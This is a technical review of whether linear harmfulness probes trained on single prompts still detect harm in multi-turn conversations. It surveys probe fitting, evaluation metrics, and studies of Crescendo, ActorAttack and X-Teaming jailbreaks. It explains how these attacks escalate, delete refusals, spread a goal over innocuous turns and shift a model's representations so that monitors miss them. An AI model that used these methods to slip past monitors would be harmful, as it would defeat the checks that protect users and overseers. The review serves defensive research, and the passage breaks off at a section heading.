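# Whether Linear Probes Trained on Single-Turn Harmfulness Data Transfer to Multi-Turn Dialogue

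## Linear probes, conversations and what counts as transfer

A linear probe is a small classifier that works on a neural network's internal activations instead of its input or output. A language model computes a long vector of activations at every layer for every piece of text. The probe multiplies one of these vectors by a fixed vector of weights and adds a constant to get a single score. To build a probe for harmfulness, researchers run the model on prompts that ask for something dangerous and on prompts that don't, then find the weights that best separate the two groups. Running the probe adds very little computation because the model already computes the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes findings that informed Google DeepMind's deployment of probes against cyber misuse.

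Most of this research uses isolated prompts. But people talk to chatbots in conversations, and an attacker can sometimes use several messages to get what a model would refuse to provide in one. Researchers disagree about whether a probe trained on single-turn data still works in that setting. Some hold that the harmfulness signal stays readable throughout a conversation. Others hold that the conversation history makes the model represent harmful content as benign. Sceptics doubt that the probe ever learned harmfulness rather than the wording of its training prompts. Part of the disagreement arises because the sides measure different things and define success differently.

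### Fitting a direction in the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each of them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector, the residual stream, as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer adds to it twice. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$ as $x_i^{(l)}$, which gives

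$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The subscript $1{:}i$ matters for conversations because attention at token $i$ draws only on tokens 1 to $i$. The last token of a message can therefore carry information about everything before it, and earlier messages may change its vector even if the message itself stays the same. Later turns do not change what the model computed at earlier ones.

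The simpler way to fit a harmfulness direction is to subtract one class mean from the other. With $\mu_H$ for the mean activation over harmful prompts and $\mu_B$ for the mean over harmless ones,

$$r = \mu_H - \mu_B, \qquad s(x) = r \cdot x + b,$$

where $s(x)$ is the score and a natural choice of constant, $b = -\,r\cdot(\mu_H+\mu_B)/2$, puts the boundary halfway between the means. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions for this step. They computed one such vector for every layer and for several token positions, then kept the one that did best at switching refusal off and on in validation tests.

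Logistic regression is the usual alternative. It models the probability that an input is harmful as $p(x) = \sigma(w\cdot x + b)$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and picks $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i))\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. The last term penalises large weights. A probe needs something of the sort because it usually has far more coordinates than examples. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fits probes to at most 450 prompts in spaces of 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions, and with numbers like these some weight vector will separate almost any labelling of the training prompts perfectly. Only scores on held-out prompts mean anything.

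The two methods can settle on different directions even with the same data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why. If some unrelated feature varies a lot in the data and its direction is not at right angles to the one of interest, logistic regression tilts away from it to reduce the interference, while the difference of means does not. (They show that one can add a similar tilt to the difference of means by multiplying it by the inverse covariance matrix of the data, and they recommend this only where the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.)

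A two-dimensional example shows how the choice between difference of means and logistic regression can affect transfer. Let an activation be $(y+f,\ f)$, where $y$ is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and $f$ is an unrelated feature, such as formality, that varies widely in both classes. The class means differ by $(1, 0)$, but logistic regression learns a direction near $(1,-1)$, because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels $f$. If a conversation raises $f$ by $c$, the difference-of-means score rises by $c$ for every input and the logistic score doesn't change. If the conversation instead adds $c$ to the second coordinate alone, the logistic score falls by $c$ and the difference-of-means score doesn't change. Neither method is safer in general, because a direction that cancels noise in single prompts may be more sensitive to other changes that a conversation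 introduces.

Researchers in this field first applied both methods to single prompts. Zou and colleagues (2023) named the study of concepts as directions in activation space "representation engineering". It contrasts mean activations over paired inputs, and Arditi and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to refusal. Husieva and Alvarez (2026) observe in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* that most of this literature concerns single-turn attacks. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates the idea of one direction per concept, as it reports a distinct direction for each of several categories of refusal.

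### Which token to read

The probe takes one vector, so researchers must choose which token to read it from. With a single prompt the choice is easy, since only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. However, chat models wrap each user message in a template of special markers, so researchers may read either the last token of the message itself or one of the markers that follow it. Arditi and colleagues read the markers. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two positions and concludes that the last token of the message mainly reflects harmfulness and the final marker mainly refusal. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which concerns whether a model will answer correctly, tunes the position by cross-validation. Tsatsos leaves out the template and averages over the last eight tokens of the prompt. The differences are small,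 and all of these positions lie at the end of the prompt.

A conversation has many such endings. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn interaction, write the history before the model's reply at turn $t$ as

$$h_t = (q_1, r_1, q_2, r_2, \dots, q_t),$$

with $q$ for the user's messages and $r$ for the replies. A single prompt is the case $h_1 = q_1$. At turn ten there are ten user messages, each with a last token and a closing marker, plus nine replies that the model itself wrote. Reading only the end of the final turn keeps closest to how the probe learned, and attention does at least make the whole history available there. But available is not the same as present: the model may or may not have carried the relevant part of turn three forward to that token, in a form that the probe's one direction picks up. Reading at every turn avoids this bet and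 produces ten scores, which then need a pooling rule.

### Where the harm sits

The right place to read depends on where the harm is, and so does the label against which to judge the score.

A user might chat about gardening for six turns, then in the seventh ask outright for something the model should refuse. Anyone who saw only the seventh message would label it harmful, so the single-turn label still applies. If the probe scores this request high on its own but low in the conversation, it has missed a harmful request, and a different definition of harm can't explain the low score.

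Transfer is harder to judge when the meaning of the final turn depends on earlier ones. A message that asks for "the exact quantities" is harmless after a bread recipe and harmful after a discussion of explosives, so the label has to apply to the message together with its history. A probe shows transfer in such cases only if it gives the same words a higher score after the harmful history than after the innocent one. A probe that scores the message as benign in both cases may be doing what its single-turn training data rewarded.

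The hardest case is a harmful goal spread over turns that are each harmless. *NeuroFilter* (2026), a paper on privacy guardrails for AI agents, gives the example of mosaic attacks, in which every sub-request looks innocuous but the answers together amount to something forbidden. It argues that probing single turns works against explicit attacks but can fail against these. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, test a text classifier on a dataset by Gibbs and colleagues that pairs each complete harmful prompt with a version that spreads its instructions over several user turns, in a word-substitution cipher. For such data, each label should describe the conversation up to a given turn, and copying the whole conversation's label onto every turn would be a mistake. An honest user might have written the same opening message,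 and no classifier could tell the two apart at that point, because later tokens don't affect the representations of earlier ones. A low score at turn one is then correct, and an average over turns that counts it as an error understates the probe's performance.

Even when applied to a whole conversation, "harmful" can mean two things. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) points out that some datasets mark a conversation as a jailbreak when the user has attempted one, and others only when the assistant has produced disallowed content. A probe at the end of the final user turn runs before the reply exists, so if the label depends on the attack's success, the probe has to predict what the model will do as well as what the user wants. Husieva and Alvarez fit their harmfulness directions by contrasting harmful and benign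 goals, and fit a separate direction to whether the attack succeeded, as judged from the final reply.

Most of the evidence on conversations comes from a few families of multi-turn attack. Husieva and Alvarez ran three of them against open models with seven to nine billion parameters.

- Crescendo escalates gradually. It opens with messages that look benign or only faintly suspicious and moves step by step towards the harmful objective. When the model refuses, the attack deletes that exchange from the history and tries again.
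- ActorAttack approaches its goal through linked characters. It builds a network of fictional actors connected in meaning to the objective, asks about them, and holds the harmful content back until late in the conversation.
- X-Teaming plans first and executes afterwards, with several cooperating AI agents that write out an explicit strategy and then carry it out turn by turn.
- Human-written jailbreaks come from people instead of an attack program. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, list the MHJ dataset at 537 conversations of 2 to 34 turns, covering 406 distinct harmful intents.

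None of these families neatly matches one location of harm. A Crescendo conversation can begin with harmless turns, continue with messages whose meaning depends on context, and end with a request explicit enough for any filter to catch. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that this growing explicitness may be one reason later turns are easier to classify in their data. Crescendo also changes the probe's input by deleting refusals, so the remaining transcript shows a model that has complied at every turn so far.

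Recorded attacks also cannot show how a probe performs against an attacker that adapts to it. Li and colleagues distinguish static evaluation, on transcripts fixed in advance, from interactive evaluation, where the next message depends on the last reply. An attack program interacts with the model it is attacking, but a researcher who later runs a probe over the saved transcripts is doing a static test, because the attacks were not adapted to the probe.

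### Scores, thresholds and errors

Researchers most often summarise a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_H > s_B) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_H = s_B).$$

AUROC is the fraction of harmful–harmless pairs in which the probe scores the harmful example higher. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because only the order of the scores matters, adding a constant to every score does not change AUROC.

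A working filter also needs a threshold, the score above which it flags an input. At a given threshold, the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the probe flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that it lets through. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the miss rate, or leaves them unchanged. AUROC summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds, so it does not show whether the threshold in use is sensible.

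### Three meanings of transfer

"The probe transfers to conversations" can mean that the ranking holds, with harmful conversations still scoring above harmless ones. It can also mean that the threshold holds, so that the cut-off chosen on single prompts gives about the same error rates on conversations. Or it can mean that the fitted direction is the same, so that a new probe trained on conversations would have roughly the same weights. Papers tend to use "transfer" for whichever of these they measured.

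An invented example shows how a shift in scores can leave a probe's ranking intact but make a fixed threshold misclassify prompts. Four harmful prompts, presented alone, score 2, 3, 4 and 5. Four benign ones score −3, −2, −1 and 0, and the filter flags everything above 1. The example assumes that placing each prompt at the end of a conversation adds 3 to its score. The last row is for a conversation that subtracts 3 instead.

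| | Harmful scores | Benign scores | AUROC | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 2, 3, 4, 5 | −3, −2, −1, 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Conversation adds 3 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Conversation subtracts 3 | −1, 0, 1, 2 | −6, −5, −4, −3 | 1 | 0% | 75% |

Adding 3 to every score makes the filter flag half of the benign inputs, and subtracting 3 makes it miss three quarters of the harmful ones. AUROC is 1 in both cases, so reporting only AUROC would make both look like complete successes.

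If the history adds a vector $\delta$ to the activation, the new score is $w\cdot(x+\delta)+b = s(x) + w\cdot\delta$. When $\delta$ is the same for every input, all scores move together, and a new threshold corrects for the shift. In the row where the conversation adds 3, a threshold of 4 gives no errors. That threshold would miss three of the four harmful prompts presented alone, however, so a filter that handles both kinds of input would have to detect which kind it has received. When the single prompts are pooled with the conversations that add 3, the ranking also gets worse, because a benign message late in a conversation can now match or outscore a harmful one with nothing before it. Of the 64 harmful–benign pairs, the probe orders 61 correctly, ties two and gets one wrong, for an AUROC of 62/64, or about 0.97. Real conversations differ in length and subject, so $\delta$ presumably varies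 among them too, and more variation along $w$ makes the ranking worse.

A threshold set on single-turn data can fail on other single-turn data, so when it fails in dialogue, the dialogue is only one possible cause. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words, and chose the threshold that caught 90% of its unsafe prompts. On toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, that threshold caught only 19% to 34%, depending on the model, because those prompts received lower scores. The probes also became worse at ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones, with AUROC falling from 0.88–0.93 on XSTest to 0.67–0.84 on OR-Bench, but this decline was much milder than the rise in the miss rate from 10% to at least 66%.

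The strictest of the three meanings of transfer is that the direction stays the same, but in practice this may be the least important. Researchers measure it by the angle between two fitted vectors. Tsatsos compared base models with models later trained from them, again on single prompts, and found that the direction from safe to unsafe had rotated by 17° to 35°. But when the base model's probe was applied to the later model, its AUROC on XSTest rose or fell by no more than 0.027.

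Part of the reason is geometrical. Suppose that the scores of each class follow a bell curve of the same spread $\sigma$, with means $d'\sigma$ apart. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one then has mean $d'\sigma$ and spread $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(d'/\sqrt{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both classes are equally round clouds in activation space, a probe at an angle $\theta$ to the best direction keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation $d'$. For a rotation of 30° that is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. The probes in Tsatsos's distilled models (successors that had learned from a stronger model's written reasoning) kept more than this, 88% to 98%, perhaps because some of the rotation went into directions that the probe's weights ignore.

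The angle between two probe directions also depends on how the activations are scaled, because a few coordinates of the residual stream take very large values and can dominate the comparison. Tsatsos found that without rescaling, the cosine for a single model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across subsets of the same data. A low cosine between a single-turn direction and one fitted to conversations is therefore weak evidence that the single-turn probe has stopped working. The probe can also fail when the cosine is high, since the scores along an unchanged direction can shift, or spread until the classes overlap.

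A drop in any of these measures could have more than one cause, and Husieva and Alvarez name two candidates. The earlier turns may change the model's activations through attention, moving the current message away from where the probe's direction would place it. Or the attacker's messages, which tend to be more indirect and narrative than the training prompts, may cause the probe to fail even without any earlier turns.

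## The view that harmfulness stays readable in a conversation

A conversation can change a model's activations without erasing the difference between harmful and harmless requests. On the most optimistic view of transfer, this usually happens, so even when an attack gets the model to comply, a probe at the right token can still detect from the activations that the request is harmful. The idea comes from single-prompt experiments by Zhao and colleagues, in which harmfulness and refusal could be separated in the model's activations. Husieva and Alvarez then looked for the same separation in multi-turn attacks.

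### Harmfulness and refusal at neighbouring tokens

Zhao and colleagues first deleted the template markers that follow the user's message. The refusal rate on a set of harmful instructions then fell from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B, from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B, and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B. The model has processed the whole request by the last word of the message, so part of the refusal apparently forms at the markers. The activations just before the markers might encode something other than refusal.

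Ordinary prompts can't show what that is, because models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones. The informative cases are the model's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues computed the mean activation of refused harmful instructions and that of accepted harmless ones, then checked which mean the mistakes were closer to. For an activation $h$ at layer $l$, their score is

$$s^l(h)=\cos\big(h,\ \mu^l_{\text{refused harmful}}\big)-\cos\big(h,\ \mu^l_{\text{accepted harmless}}\big).$$

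At the last token of the message, harmful instructions that the model had accepted mostly scored as harmful, and harmless instructions that it had refused mostly scored as harmless. At the final marker the pattern reversed, and the scores for these mistakes mostly matched the model's behaviour instead. The team also tested the markers in between and two tokens before the end of the message, but only the last token of the message scored both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in all three models.

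Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found the same split in 15 models with a different test. They took prompts that one model refuses and another answers. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which model A's harm score predicts A's own refusals on the prompts where A and B disagree. Their statistic is

$$\Pi_{AB}=\pi_{AB}+\pi_{BA}-1.$$

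$\Pi$ is zero if both models give each prompt the same score, because any ranking that fits A's refusals then misfits B's by the same amount. It is positive if each model's score follows its own decisions. The model's probability of opening its reply with a refusal, a direct readout of the decision, gave a $\Pi$ of 0.45 to 0.49. Scores from the last token of the message were largely independent of the individual model's decision, while scores from the final marker followed it.

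Other work supports the same conclusion. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that, in a multilingual model, the cosine between the harm direction and the change in the residual stream that accompanies a refusal never exceeds 0.10 in absolute value at any layer. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that activations at the marker where the model commits to a reply effectively use about 9 to 15 dimensions in each of four models. At tokens of the text itself, they use more than 33 in the three models with a reported figure. A probe at the marker may therefore have access to less of the request's content.

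### Steering and reply inversion

Clusters of activations are correlational evidence, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness direction affects what the model does by adding it to the activations of harmless instructions. Llama 3 then refused up to 94% of them, at layer 9. When they added the refusal direction at layer 11, it refused all of them. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did.

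Both directions can make a model refuse, so this experiment doesn't tell them apart, but the reply-inversion test does. The researchers appended a question asking whether the user's prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. A harmless instruction should then produce "No", a word that otherwise goes with refusing. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions moved the answer towards "Certainly", as if the model now classified them as harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". With harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't.

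The team added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the appended question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the question and the markers, because it had little effect otherwise. This difference may explain some of the contrast between the two directions. The team also had to reword the question for some models.

This objection does not undermine the result for the harmfulness direction, which is the paper's most relevant result for dialogue. The team changed only the earlier tokens, and the answer to a later question also changed. The model can access those tokens only through attention, so it carries information about harmfulness forward, at least within one message.

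A single harmfulness direction may still be too simple. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the directions for other kinds of harm, while the corresponding average for refusal directions was 0.89. Subtracting the hate, harassment and violence direction made the model answer "No" for all harmful instructions in that category. Subtracting the political campaigning direction had this effect on only 32% of the same instructions, and subtracting the average direction over all categories had it on 52%.

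### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned their score into a detector, Latent Guard. It averages $s^l$ over all layers at the last token of the message and flags the prompt if the average is not negative. The two means come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The table compares Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a language model that Meta fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. Each cell gives Latent Guard's accuracy, then Llama Guard 3's, in per cent.

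| Test prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak by adversarial suffix | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
| Jailbreak by persuasion | 41.6 / 0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Jailbreak by prompt template | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmless but refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Harmful but accepted | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

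All the jailbreak prompts had succeeded against the model, so every correct answer in those rows is a case where the model complied but its activations still showed that the request was harmful. The persuasion prompts are probably the closest to a multi-turn attack, since both surround the request with plausible reasons. Latent Guard does far better on them than Llama Guard 3, but it still misses between 25% and 58%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that persuasion sometimes makes the harmfulness score itself negative.

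They also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful instructions with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful instructions, but the harmfulness scores of those instructions hardly changed.

The detector did worse on data from other sources. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, it caught 34.0% of unsafe messages with Qwen2 and 31.7% with Llama 3, compared with 47.2% for Llama Guard 3. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught 20–51% of the unsafe texts, depending on the category. Adding a small number of harmful examples from that dataset, such as 50, raised the range to 83–95%. This suggests that the activations held a usable signal that the original means didn't capture. But the figures cover only unsafe categories, so some of the gain may come from the detector flagging more texts of every kind.

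Mishra and colleagues also found that a classifier using only word frequencies ranked reworded prompts by harmfulness more accurately than the original Latent Guard did, in every model they tested. Their results support the claim that harmfulness is separate from refusal much more strongly than they support Latent Guard as a detector.

### Four directions from attacks on three models

Husieva and Alvarez applied this approach to conversations, attacking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it with Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. They fit their directions using JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful goals with 100 benign ones on the same topics. GPT-4o played the attacker and made 20 attempts at each goal per framework, with at most ten turns per attempt. They read activations at eight layers, spaced by relative depth so that the models were comparable.

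They computed four directions, all as differences of means.

| Direction | What it contrasts | Where the examples come from |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | Harmful and benign goals | Each goal alone, as one message |
| Depth-matched | Harmful and benign goals | The same goals, each after a number of benign filler turns |
| Final-turn | Harmful and benign goals | The last turn of a conversation that an attack framework generated for the goal |
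| Outcome | Successful and failed attacks | The last turns of multi-turn attacks |

According to the methods section, the single-turn, depth-matched and final-turn directions come from the last token of the user's message. The outcome direction, a stand-in for refusal, comes from the end-of-turn marker. An automated judge scored the last reply of each harmful conversation from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as success.

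Husieva and Alvarez took the test goals, 50 harmful and 50 benign, from another dataset, WildJailbreak. They kept only candidates that were relatively dissimilar in meaning to the JailbreakBench goals, so that a direction couldn't succeed just because the test goals closely resembled the training goals.

Harmful and benign conversations became easier to separate as they went on. AUROC was lowest at early turns and substantially higher at middle and late ones, most clearly for Crescendo and ActorAttack. The final-turn direction achieved the highest AUROC overall and stayed consistent across layers. The single-turn and depth-matched directions varied more and were less robust in the earlier layers. (Husieva and Alvarez also varied how much of the conversation the model saw, and separation was generally best with the full history.)

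If the single-turn direction did worse than the final-turn direction only because its examples came from the start of a conversation, the depth-matched direction, which adds filler turns, should have closed the gap. It apparently didn't, so the final-turn direction's advantage more likely comes from the content of the attack conversations.

The strongest separation appeared in the middle to late layers. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar pattern for single prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. The cosine similarity between a harmful prompt's last-token activation and the harm direction at the same layer stays near zero up to about layer 8, rises steadily through the middle layers, and ends at about 0.4 or more. Benign prompts show no such rise, and the pattern also holds in three other model families. A weak score in an early layer is therefore not evidence that a conversation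 has made harmfulness harder to detect.

Final-turn directions transferred unevenly between attack frameworks and generally worked best on conversations from the framework that produced them. Within-framework results were strongest for Crescendo and ActorAttack, and transfer involving X-Teaming was weaker. The frameworks' directions had low to moderate cosine similarity, and X-Teaming's was nearly orthogonal to the others.

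The harmfulness directions also had only weak cosine similarity with the outcome directions. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks don't work by suppressing the model's representation of harmfulness. However, the outcome direction may be less stable for a reason unrelated to conversations, because a direction fitted to attack success may reflect quirks of one particular model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared small models trained on the same data. Rates of compliance across jailbreak prompts correlated at 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run and at 0.811 between models from different runs.

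### How directions can differ and still rank well

It may seem odd that directions with low cosine similarity can do the same job, but a rotated probe keeps much of its separation. If the two classes are round Gaussian clouds of unit variance with means 3 apart, a probe at angle $\theta$ to the ideal direction has

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(\theta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{3\cos\theta}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

The table also gives the miss rate at a threshold that flags 1% of benign inputs. The last column gives $\cos^2\theta$, the cosine between two probes that are each at angle $\theta$ to the ideal direction but deviate from it in unrelated ways.

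| Angle to the ideal direction | AUROC | Miss rate at 1% false positives | Cosine between two such probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 35° | 0.96 | 45% | 0.67 |
| 60° | 0.86 | 80% | 0.25 |

Two probes can each reach an AUROC of 0.86 even if the cosine between them is only 0.25. If they deviate in opposite directions, the angle between them is 120° and their cosine is −0.5, but neither AUROC changes. However, at the strict threshold, each probe would miss four out of five harmful inputs.

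Deviations of this size can arise from sampling error alone. With $n$ examples per class and $k$ dimensions of equal variance, the error in the difference of means has an expected squared length of $2k/n$. This gives

$$\cos\theta\approx\frac{3}{\sqrt{9+2k/n}}.$$

For 100 examples per class, the angle is about 25° if $k$ is 100 and about 71° if $k$ is 4,000. Real activations are closer to the first case. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which studies probes for truthfulness, estimates fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. The remaining dimensions hardly affect the scores, but they can lower the cosine between two probes.

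One remedy is to weight each dimension by how much the test data vary along it. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) did this for probes of truthfulness, gender and several standard language tasks. The weighted cosine accounted for at least 93% of the variation in AUROC on new datasets in every condition, while the ordinary cosine accounted for as little as 6%. With differences of means as the reference directions, the weighted cosine accounted for 79% on the paper's main data, so the correction would probably be less precise for directions like those of Husieva and Alvarez.

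A less favourable explanation for low cosines with good AUROC is that the probes may respond to different cues that both happen to separate the classes, such as subject matter and tone. Even an arbitrary direction can do better than chance when the classes differ in many ways. In the data from *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), arbitrary directions had a mean AUROC of about 0.6. Moderate transfer between attack frameworks therefore doesn't show that their directions share a representation of harm.

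### How demanding the test was

Most of the benign test goals in Husieva and Alvarez are easy to distinguish from the harmful ones. They include asking why Napoleon invaded Russia, how to cook a turkey in a roasting bag, and what it costs to enter the Grand Canyon. The harmful goals concern subjects such as phishing, weapons and self-harm, and the selection favoured candidates that a moderation system rated most harmful. A few benign goals are closer to harmful subjects, such as asking what "doxxing" means, but a probe that had learned only to recognise alarming subjects would still classify most of this set correctly.

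The fitting data guard against that better than the test data do. Husieva and Alvarez credit the subtraction within topic-matched pairs, although the mean of the pairwise differences is the same vector as the difference of the two class means:

$$\frac1n\sum_i(h_i-b_i)=\bar h-\bar b.$$

Topic can't distinguish the two classes when both contain the same topics in the same proportions. The test set lacks this balance. The filter for dissimilarity may have worsened the imbalance, because JailbreakBench's benign goals share topics with its harmful ones, and discarding candidates that resemble them pushes the benign test goals towards unrelated subjects.

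Even with matched topics, the final-turn direction could encode how attackers write rather than harmfulness. Its harmful examples come from attacks and its benign examples from ordinary dialogues, and an attacker that escalates, invents characters or follows a plan may write differently from an ordinary user. This would explain why a direction works best on its own framework. It could also explain the rise over turns, as the attacker's strategy becomes more visible. A genuine harmfulness signal that takes a different form in each attack would produce the same results, so these results don't distinguish the two explanations. Benign conversations written in the style of each attack would help to separate them.

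The paper is also inconsistent about where it measured the main effect. The abstract places the growing separability at the end-of-turn token, while the methods section assigns the harmfulness analyses to the last token of the message. This matters because Zhao and colleagues' findings suggest that separability at the end-of-turn token could partly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. The paper also labels one direction "single-turn", but an appendix describes it only as the difference between harmful and benign inputs at the attacker's last instruction token, which could also describe a direction computed from conversations. The reported advantage of this direction over the outcome direction is so far weak evidence about probes trained on single prompts.

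### A readable signal and a probe that reads it

The final-turn direction is a refitted probe, so its success supports the claim that some linear direction separates harmful conversations from benign ones, but not the claim that the direction fitted to single prompts does so. The single-turn direction did worse and varied more, and Husieva and Alvarez offer their results as a possible explanation for why single-turn probes degrade in conversations. They report rankings and angles but don't test whether a threshold chosen on single prompts still works.

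*ALTSTEER* (2026), which proposes a way to steer models from flat refusals towards constructive alternatives, includes a small experiment that comes closer to testing a fixed detector. The method's gate checks whether the final token's activation aligns with a refusal-related direction. The gate fired on 93.0% of harmful prompts presented alone, and on 89.5% when a benign question on a related topic and the model's answer came first. This 3.5-point drop means that the share of missed prompts rose by half, from 7.0% to 10.5%. The experiment also tested only explicit requests, and the gate's signal concerns refusal more than harmfulness.

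One harmless exchange disturbs a conversation only mildly compared with ten turns of an attack. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa, though representations of generic information mostly stay the same.

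## The view that conversation history makes harmful content look benign to the model

A more pessimistic view of transfer is that the conversation history in a long attack changes how the model represents the harmful content itself, until the activations behind a harmful answer resemble those behind an ordinary one. A probe trained on single prompts would then miss the attack for much the same reason that the model complies with it. The most direct evidence for this view comes from *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, a workshop paper by Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025).

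### One response with more and more history

The team took finished Crescendo conversations and looked only at the last response, the one in which the model supplies the harmful content. If a conversation consists of prompts $p_1,\dots,p_n$ and responses $r_1,\dots,r_n$, they gave the model its last $k$ pairs,

$$x_k=(p_{n-k+1},\,r_{n-k+1},\,\dots,\,p_n,\,r_n),$$

and recorded the activations at the tokens of $r_n$. At $k=1$ the model processes only the final message and the response to it, and at $k=n$ it processes the whole conversation. The response is the same text every time, so any change in its activations has to come from the earlier turns. This is the best feature of the design, because it rules out the wording of the response as the cause of a trend.

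To train classifiers on those activations, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran 2,400 prompt-response pairs with harmful responses and 2,400 with harmless ones through Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each response token became one training example, a vector of 4,096 numbers from the model's last layer. They did the same at layer 20 for a version of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned to resist jailbreaks. The classifiers were small neural networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, so they could learn curved boundaries that a linear probe can't. They reached accuracies of 0.997 and 0.999 on held-out single-turn data.

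These accuracies may overstate how well the classifiers detect harm. The paper describes a random 80/20 split of a dataset of tokens, which could put neighbouring tokens from one response on both sides of the split. In addition, an uncensored language model wrote the harmful examples, while the harmless ones include instructional conversations from the UltraChat dataset, so a classifier can score well partly by recognising the source. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it's difficult to know how far their results capture the model's notion of harmfulness.

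When the team added earlier turns, the share of response tokens classified as harmful tended to fall in both versions of the model, usually most sharply between one turn and two. With the whole conversation in context, the response lay closer to the harmless training data than to the harmful data. Only a conversation about modifying a firearm lacked the sharp first drop. The team suggests that its subject may lie outside the range of the harmful training examples, in which case its scores are weak evidence either way.

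When the team replaced the history with the attack's goal, stated as a direct request, and kept the same final response, the share of tokens classified as harmful rose considerably in every conversation. The classifiers can therefore flag these tokens, so unfamiliar response text alone doesn't explain the earlier fall. However, the harmful training pairs also typically began with explicit requests, so the classifiers may respond to traces of the request that attention has carried into the response, as well as to the response's own content.

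Bullwinkel and colleagues offer a possible explanation of how Crescendo works. Each message lacks explicit harmful content, so the model treats it as an ordinary question and answers it. The answer then becomes part of the context for the next question. By the last turn the context contains everything the model needs to produce the harmful output, but its activations have stayed in the benign region throughout. (Hiding the model's earlier responses raised the harmful share in some conversations and made much less difference in others, so the user's messages probably do a good part of the work.)

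### Circuit breakers as a single-turn defence

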